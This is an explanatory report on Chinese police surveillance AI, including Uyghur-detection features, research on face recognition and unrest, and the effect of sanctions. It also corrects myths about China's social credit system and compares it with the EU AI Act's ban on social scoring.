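Some Chinese surveillance software classifies faces by ethnicity. It marks a face as Uyghur or not, or as belonging to a minority, without needing to identify the person. The police asked for this function. In *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, Healy (2021) found it in national standards, tenders and company patents, and his later white paper names Hikvision as a co-author of such standards.

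In 2019 IPVM found a Hikvision product page that listed Uyghur recognition as a camera feature. Hikvision took down the page and later told a Danish newspaper that the function "was not focused on any single ethnic group" and that a firmware update had removed it (Biometric Update's *Hikvision claims to have phased out minority recognition in biometric surveillance software*). IPVM saw no proof of the removal, and two later documents are evidence against it. A December 2022 contract in the southern province of Hainan specified Hikvision software with Uyghur detection (The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023)). A software guide that IPVM found online in October 2023 had a field for "are they an ethnic minority". Hikvision deleted the guide when IPVM asked about it.

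Dahua, Hikvision's main Chinese rival, advertised "real-time Uyghur warnings" in documents for police systems. Dahua thanked IPVM for pointing out an "error" in its documentation, according to Biometric Update's *Surprises in China's ongoing biometric surveillance of its Uyghurs*.

The main document on Megvii is a 2018 test report that IPVM and the Washington Post published in 2020. The telecom company Huawei had run Megvii's software on its own equipment and recorded that a "Uyghur alert" passed. Huawei said this was only a test and nobody had used the system in the real world. Megvii said it did not design its products to label ethnic groups. SenseTime filed a patent application in 2019 that included the example of a search for a bearded Uyghur man in sunglasses. The company later called the reference regrettable.

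A patent application shows that a company thought of a function, a test report shows that it worked at least once, and a product page shows that it was for sale. The Hainan contract shows that a customer ordered it. None of these documents shows police using it. The best evidence of that is a New York Times investigation from April 2019, which found that police in the central Chinese city of Sanmenxia had screened faces for Uyghurs 500,000 times in a month.

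### Does police AI reduce protest?

The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman have made the most thorough attempt to measure whether this technology strengthens the government. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined three sets of data:

- 9,267 episodes of local unrest from 2014 to 2020, drawn from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They include protests, political demands and threats such as calls for a boycott.
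- Nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, which the economists matched with a list of 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies. Police and other security bodies had awarded these companies 28,023 contracts.
- The software that each company registered with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, as a measure of innovation.

"AI-tocracy" first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy more face recognition. It compared each prefecture, an administrative area between a province and a county, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose little before the unrest, so the police were probably responding to it.

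An economic slump or some other factor might still have caused both the unrest and the police purchases. The economists therefore repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days with unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather, but should not otherwise affect police purchasing. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. However, the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 different splits was 0.24, much closer to the original result.

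The second test was whether the purchases reduce later unrest. Police buy more face recognition in restive places, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protest. The economists instead estimated an equation of this form, with adjustments for the prefecture, the quarter and local economic conditions:

unrest = a × favourable weather + b × police AI + c × (favourable weather × police AI)

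"Favourable" weather makes unrest more likely, and "police AI" is the stock of face recognition contracts up to the previous quarter. If c is negative, the same weather produces less unrest where the police own more of the technology. The estimates were 0.92 for a and −0.23 for c, so one standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter, though the true reduction could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about half. The reduction was more than half for AI and high-resolution cameras together, while cameras alone had no measurable effect.

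AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect (−0.04). This suggests that police use matters, not just a local government's wealth or competence. But the estimates are so imprecise that the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Third, Beraja and colleagues studied companies after their first police contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest. Within two years these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent, and about five of the ten were for commercial customers. They were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract, in prefectures with similar unrest, came from a body outside the police. Only about one per cent of companies with such police contracts exported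 at all. Companies without contracts did not seem to lose out.

There is fairly strong evidence that unrest leads to purchases, but weaker evidence that purchases reduce unrest, partly because GDELT relies on news reports. If police forces that buy face recognition also become better at keeping protests out of the news, the data would show the same decline. The economists reply that censors have generally not suppressed reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats. The study's design cannot measure the technology's total effect. In the estimates that include cameras, the better-equipped prefectures had more unrest in average weather, probably because unrest had prompted the purchases. The study also doesn't show how the technology might reduce unrest, for example whether it helps police find organisers or frightens people into staying at home.

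In one of the study's lesser-known results, police departments that bought face recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs. This bears on Minxin Pei's argument about human labour because it suggests that the software replaces some patrol work, though it does not show whether the Party needs fewer informants. The economists do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

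### What the sanctions did

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List because of abuses in Xinjiang. Twenty were government bodies in the region, mostly police, and the other eight were companies, including Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii. Suppliers now need a licence to export US technology to any of the 28. The listing does not bar the companies from selling to the Chinese police.

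In June 2021 President Biden signed an order barring Americans from investing in Hikvision. In December the US Treasury extended the ban to SenseTime, just before the company was due to list its shares in Hong Kong, and accused it of developing software to identify Uyghurs. SenseTime called the accusation unfounded. It postponed the listing but completed it later that month.

Hikvision has also lost access to foreign customers. A 2018 law bars US federal agencies from buying its cameras, and in November 2022 the US communications regulator stopped approving its new equipment. That same month, Britain told government departments to stop installing Chinese cameras at sensitive sites. Canada ordered Hikvision's Canadian subsidiary to close in June 2025. These governments mostly cited their own national security rather than Xinjiang.

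The Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a research group in Washington, has examined what the police still buy. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) covers procurement in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Hikvision and Uniview, another camera maker under US sanctions, remain major manufacturers of the equipment. Most projects rely on domestic distributors, especially the three largest telecom companies. *Digital Surveillance in Tibet* (Namgyal, 2026) also uses procurement records to examine the role of two of these companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, in Tibet.

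The C4ADS dataset covers government purchases of all kinds, not just surveillance. It has about 346,000 records, nearly half of them from Inner Mongolia, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) reports that C4ADS picked out the contracts containing at least two of 165 surveillance terms, which left 368 in Xinjiang. Public security bureaus were the named buyers in 55 of these, or 15 per cent, a surprisingly small share given that Kondi calls them the primary buyers. The market is fragmented. The leading supplier, Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology, had 14 contracts, and China Mobile's Xinjiang branch had ten. C4ADS acknowledges that the authorities may not publish their most sensitive contracts.

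The Xinjiang records show that the sanctions did not drive the sanctioned firms out of the police market. The records begin in September 2020, almost a year after the Entity List additions, so they cannot show whether the firms sold less than before. Hikvision's total revenue still rose from 57.7 billion renminbi in 2019 to 92.5 billion in 2024, though it might have grown faster without sanctions.

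Kondi attributes this to China now having a large surveillance industry of its own, which limits the reach of measures aimed at named manufacturers. The report recommends targeting distributors and end users as well. An earlier study, C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026), suggests that this would be difficult. It found that China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary runs at least four data centres in the region and still holds contracts with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation, although its parent company is under US sanctions. It also found Xinjiang tenders for chips too weak to fall under US export controls.

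### American and other foreign suppliers

Foreign companies helped build the Chinese system and still supply parts of it. The Associated Press made the broadest case for this in *Silicon Valley enabled brutal mass detention and surveillance in China, internal documents show* (2025), which drew on leaked emails and confidential company and government documents and concluded that American companies had to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state. In one example, Landasoft, a former sales agent for IBM, based a predictive policing platform in Xinjiang on a copy of IBM's i2 analysis software. IBM said it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and had no record of selling i2 to the Xinjiang police.

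More recent sales often involve general-purpose parts. Police bodies in Xinjiang appear to have bought at least 481 hard drives from the American companies Seagate and Western Digital in early to mid-2022, some designed for surveillance (Radio Free Asia's *China buys up US technology to keep tabs on its citizens*). In Tibet, a police platform that pools data from existing systems runs on a database from the American company Oracle, according to Turquoise Roof and Tibet Watch's *Weaponising Big Data*. After Nvidia's chips appeared in the Hainan contract for Uyghur detection, the company said it could not stop third parties from naming its products in their designs (Turkistan Times' *GPU giant says you can't stop secondary sales*). Sales of these parts are hard to control because the parts pass through resellers and have many ordinary uses.

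Tatlow and Feng report that a subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than ten million dollars in 2021 and 2023 for fingerprint and palm print systems for the Hong Kong police. The first payment came a year after Beijing imposed the national security law on the city.

### The three firms in 2026

Hikvision is still the world's largest supplier of video surveillance equipment, though sanctions limit its access to foreign markets. At a cybersecurity event in Shandong province in autumn 2026, it presented new security certificates for its cameras, some of them issued under national standards it had helped write (ChinaTechNews, *Hikvision Fortifies IoT Security Protocols as Western Sanctions Pressure Global Surveillance Giant*, 2026).

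SenseTime has moved away from its original business. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, brought in nearly two thirds of its revenue in 2024. Megvii has had a harder time raising money. It applied to list in Hong Kong in 2019, shortly before the US government put it on the Entity List, but let the application lapse. It then applied in Shanghai but withdrew in 2024.

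## The social credit system and the myths about it

The social credit system is a set of Chinese policies that record whether people and firms obey laws and meet legal obligations, with penalties for those whom courts or regulators blacklist. It does not use AI to compute a single score for every citizen from camera footage, purchases and friendships, although a popular belief abroad is that it does, and that a low score keeps people off planes and their children out of good schools. Chinese courts do keep some people off planes and their children out of expensive private schools, but because those people have not complied with a court judgment.

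### What exists

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its outline for the system in June 2014 and set 2020 as the end date. It wanted to reduce fraud, unsafe food and unpaid debts. Until then, a company fined for selling bad food could register under a new name and keep operating, as the American legal scholar Jeremy Daum explains in China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018). The outline gave ministries and local governments a long list of tasks, which they carried out separately. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by the German China-research institute MERICS, counted 47 institutions involved in the system.

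One part of the social credit system is ordinary financial credit. The central bank keeps records on borrowers, and according to Daum its personal reports list debts and obligations but give no score. In Fujian province the records covered 33 million people and two million firms by June 2026, according to Fujian Daily's *《福建省社会信用条例》将于9月16日起施行* (2026).

Most of the system concerns firms. Regulators file each firm's permits, penalties and irregularities under one identification number and publish much of this online. In March 2026 the State Council went further with its *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*. The plan, which does not mention AI, requires government departments to grade firms from A to D at least once a year, mainly from official records. A firm graded D overall cannot get an A from its industry regulator. Regulators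 will treat firms according to their grades, and banks may use the grades to set loan terms. The government is thus building for companies the kind of all-round rating that it is popularly thought to give citizens.

Regulators put serious offenders on blacklists, and agencies in other fields add their own penalties under joint agreements. For example, a company blacklisted for tainted food may have trouble getting permission to trade securities. MERICS found just over 700,000 people and companies on the blacklists of 28 model cities, or about 0.5 per cent of the cities' population. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the listings were for failing to comply with court judgments.

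Some cities also run points schemes for residents. The best known is in Rongcheng, on the coast of Shandong, where residents start with 1,000 points, according to Econlife (2018). A traffic ticket costs five points, a heroic act earns 30, and drunk driving means an automatic C on a scale from AAA to D. Most people have an A. An article in a U.S. House of Representatives (2018) hearing record describes boards with photographs of the top scorers, whom passers-by discussed with pride. But the journalist Tom Hancock reported the same year that almost nobody in Rongcheng's urban areas had heard of the scheme and the villages used a very simple rating system (China Digital Times' *Jeremy Daum on China’s Social Credit System* (2018)).

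MERICS compares such schemes to airline loyalty programmes. Joining is voluntary, and the central government has banned punishments for low scores. About 15 per cent of residents had joined in Hangzhou and 5 per cent in Xiamen. Xiamen has since let residents use their scores at public hospitals, which spares them from paying a deposit in advance and queuing repeatedly to settle bills. Nearly a million had signed up for this by July 2026.

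### One unpaid judgment

Suppose a court orders a shopkeeper to pay a supplier 80,000 renminbi and he doesn't. The supplier applies to the court's enforcement division. A judge there orders the shopkeeper to pay and declare his assets, and court staff use an online system to search for his bank accounts and property. The system can find an account, but the judge has to decide whether the shopkeeper is refusing to pay or has no money.

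If the judge concludes that a debtor can pay but won't, the court puts him on the judgment defaulter list. The court's president signs the decision, as the Supreme People's Court's rules require, and staff then enter the debtor's details in a national database that anyone can search. The court also restricts his spending, which it can do even to debtors who are not on the list.

When the man tries to buy a ticket for a flight or a high-speed train, the booking system finds his identity number on a list of restricted people and refuses the sale. The check is automatic, but it only matches one number against the list, and nobody has calculated a score for him. The same restriction bars him from sending his children to expensive private schools.

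A listed debtor can ask the court to remove him by showing that he has paid or cannot pay. Once he pays, the court must delete his entry within three working days, and he can travel again. Daum said in 2018 that people had complained that it was hard to find out why they were listed and to get off the list.

The courts made about 2.34 million additions to the list and 2.67 million removals from it in 2025, according to *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily. Daum recalled more than 220,000 additions in a single month in 2018, so the rate of listing has changed little.

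### Sesame Credit and the spread of the myth

The idea of a citizen score comes in large part from Sesame Credit, a private product that Alibaba's financial affiliate launched in 2015. It gave users a three-digit score. JD Supra described such private scores as drawing on people's social networks and individual behaviour. High scorers received perks such as being able to rent a flat without a deposit.

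Sesame Credit looked like a trial run for the state because the central bank had allowed eight companies, including Alibaba's affiliate, to develop personal credit systems. In the second part of his interview with China Law & Policy, Daum points out that none of the eight received a licence. Sesame Credit predicted repayment poorly, and it had a conflict of interest because it rated people on their use of the company's own products. It became a rewards programme. It did have one real link with the state, which was that it deducted points from people who had defaulted on court fines, according to iiab.live's *Social Credit System*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

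Other parts of the myth began as real proposals. Officials in Suzhou planned to penalise video gamers through the city's points scheme, but the plan failed. Weihai, the city that administers Rongcheng, decided to leave jaywalking out of its scores. Foreign journalists also mistook the outline's 2020 end date for the launch date of a single national system. Many accounts treated the police cameras and the IJOP as part of social credit. The IJOP does flag people for everyday behaviour, but it is a separate police system.

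By 2018 Vice-President Mike Pence was repeating the myth, calling social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life", as quoted in The China Project's *Social credit system* (2018). Journalists often compared it to *Black Mirror*, a British television series with an episode in which people rate one another. Chinese internet users mocked the foreign coverage with jokes such as "-278 points: Immediate execution", according to The Spectator's *Mythbusting the social credit system*. Daum told the magazine that Western reporting was "coverage of us, seen through a mirror of China".

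### Daum's corrections

Daum works at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and runs China Law Translate, a website that publishes English translations of Chinese laws. Most of his evidence comes from the legal texts.

The false claim Daum has answered most often is that China has a national social credit score. In *Untrustworthy* (2019), he points out that neither the 2014 outline nor any other high-level document on social credit mentions one. A few dozen places had their own scores, but these had little effect on daily life. Shanghai had an app that gave users a score, but using it was voluntary and the city's social credit regulation did not mention it. Daum also writes that most citizens were unaware of even the best-known schemes, but he cites only one newspaper report for this.

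Daum compared the social credit regulations of Shanghai, Hebei, Hubei and Zhejiang and found that they focus on organisations, although many accounts assume that the system is mainly about individuals. The system often covers individuals only as the managers or owners of a firm.

Daum says the system uses records the government already had, such as fines and licences, contrary to the belief that it draws on cameras and phones. The regional rules forbid collecting data on religion, genetics, fingerprints, blood type or medical history for social credit. Xinjiang's police gathered several of these kinds of data for the IJOP. Officials could still share police data despite the rules, but Daum adds that the state has little need to control people covertly through credit records when it can detain them, as it did in Xinjiang.

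Daum also rejects the idea that the system runs on advanced technology. In Asia Society's *The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!*, he notes that the laws call for ordinary spreadsheets and that the plans involve little automation. MERICS examined practice as well as rules and concluded that social credit was the "least digitised" of China's technology-driven monitoring initiatives. Staff in the model cities often worked with Excel and the messaging app WeChat, and some uploaded their lists as images. Only 10 to 25 per cent of the records in many sectoral blacklists reached the central databases. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese law at Leiden University, also describes the system as fairly low-tech.

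These findings are about five years old, and the databases have probably improved. In September 2026 the national market regulator told its local offices to explore using AI to warn firms that they risk breaking the rules, according to Legal Daily's *市场监管总局印发指南 部署构建全流程信用修复服务机制* (2026).

Daum disputes another common claim, that the system punishes whatever behaviour the Party dislikes. He says the regional regulations define social credit information as information about compliance with laws and contracts. Daum (2021), in *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations*, adds that new draft guidance required a legal basis for all data collected and every penalty. He found an exception in rules for online chat groups, which required providers to adjust their services to each user's "credit level" without defining the term. He called this "very new and very dangerous".

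Daum traces most travel bans to the judgment defaulter list, though many reports attribute them to low scores. The aviation authority has its own blacklist for offences such as fighting at a boarding gate, and it also bars some people who have not paid fines for securities violations.

### Criticisms that survive

If social credit mainly enforces existing law, it enforces the bad laws too. Daum himself says this, citing China's limits on free speech. He also writes that China has "fewer brakes" on government experiments with technology because it lacks independent courts, free media and a healthy civil society.

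The grounds for blacklisting can be vague. MERICS found that Ningbo let environmental officials blacklist a firm for any violation they "believe" belongs on the list. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some cities blacklisted people for not wearing a mask, and Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected patient. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that had switched to teaching in Mandarin. These cases show local officials using social credit against speech and protest, so Daum's description of the rules is too reassuring about how officials apply them.

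Penalties can also be out of proportion. One company that failed to pay about 600 renminbi ended up on the same list as firms that had defaulted on billions. Daum objects that courts can impose the same restrictions on someone who fails to make a formal apology as on a polluter who fails to clean up an environmental disaster. The journalist Liu Hu found in 2017 that he could not buy a plane ticket because a court had listed him after he lost a defamation case over his reporting. The school ban punishes children for their parents' debts, and some state schools went beyond the rules by turning away defaulters' children too.

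Public shaming is part of the social credit system's design. Von Blomberg (2019) argues in *The Social Credit System and China’s Rule of Law* that the system made naming and shaming more prominent. In one place, people who phoned a defaulter heard a recorded warning before the call connected.

People have few ways to contest a listing in advance. An analysis published by the University of Cologne found that a quarter of the sectoral documents setting blacklist rules, and most of the provincial ones, had no procedure for notifying the person listed. None allowed for suspending a listing during a review. Chinese lawyers also dispute whether the aviation authority has the legal power to ban someone from flying because of a court debt.

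Anne Cheung and Yongxi Chen make a broader objection in *From Datafication to Data State*. They argue that the system judges people by data taken out of context and leaves them little room to defend their autonomy. The poor data sharing that MERICS found limits how far this has gone, but it is a technical obstacle that the government is trying to remove.

### What Chinese people think of it

Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in early 2018. About 80 per cent approved of social credit systems and 1 per cent disapproved. Approval was highest among older, richer, better-educated and urban people. But the survey asked about both commercial and government systems. Most respondents used a commercial one such as Sesame Credit, and only about 7 per cent knew they were in a government scheme. Much of the approval may therefore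 have been for a rewards programme.

Xu Xu, Kostka and Cao Xun (2022) tested whether support for the social credit system depends on what people know about it, in an experiment with 750 college students in three regions of China. Students who read about its potential for repression supported it less than those who did not, while reading about its role in keeping social order did not increase support. In a national survey of 2,028 internet users, support was higher among people who had learned about the system from state media. The experiment is the stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the information at random, but students are not typical of the population.

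People in China may also hide critical opinions from a pollster. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) measured this with list experiments, in which respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. Direct questions overstated support for the government by about 25 percentage points. If Kostka's survey overstated approval by the same amount, a small majority would still have approved, but nobody has measured the bias for this question. People can also approve of the system in general and still fear particular parts of it. In a China Youth Daily survey cited by MERICS, 84 per cent of respondents were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it.

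### The law up to late 2026

China still has no national social credit law. The government published a draft for comment in November 2022, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026. The National People's Congress Standing Committee (全国人大常委会, 2026) did not include it in its legislative plan for the year, even as a reserve project.

The Party and the State Council have instead continued to issue policy documents. Their guidelines of March 2025 call for a single system with the same rules everywhere, covering government bodies, firms, other organisations and individuals. In March 2026 the national planning agency and the central bank issued a new list of permitted penalties, partly to stop local officials from inventing their own, according to *以更有效的激励机制促进诚实守信* (2026), an editorial by the business news outlet Yicai. A list of more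 than 200 rewards followed in the autumn, including easier boarding for air passengers and perks from internet platforms.

New rules on "credit repair", the procedure for clearing one's record, took effect in April 2026. Agencies must lift the penalties once they accept that someone has put things right. According to Economic Daily, repair is free and changes the status of a record without erasing the history, but fraudsters charge people for it.

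Some of the changes make the system stricter. From December 2026, when a firm seriously breaks the statistics bureau's rules, the bureau publishes its name for one to three years, instead of one. The firm must wait a year before applying for credit repair, instead of six months. But the bureau no longer publishes the names of the firm's managers, as Securities Times' *统计严重失信企业信用管理办法新修* (2026) reports.

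### The European ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring since 2 February 2025. The ban covers selling or using AI to evaluate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only when the resulting score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered only public authorities and those acting for them, but the final law also covers private companies.

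The evidence that the popular picture of China influenced the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring is circumstantial. The European Commission's expert group on AI warned against "citizen scoring" in 2019, when the myth was already widespread, and journalists have often explained the ban by pointing to China. But the Act does not mention China, and Europe had its own cases of governments scoring people. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used risk-scoring software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud. The Commission's guidelines on the ban give a similar example, in which a welfare agency uses a spouse's nationality to estimate the risk of fraud.

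If a European country copied China's judgment defaulter list, the ban would probably not cover it. Barring a debtor from flights is a penalty in a setting unrelated to the debt, but a judge imposes it for one unmet obligation, and no AI system evaluates the debtor's behaviour.
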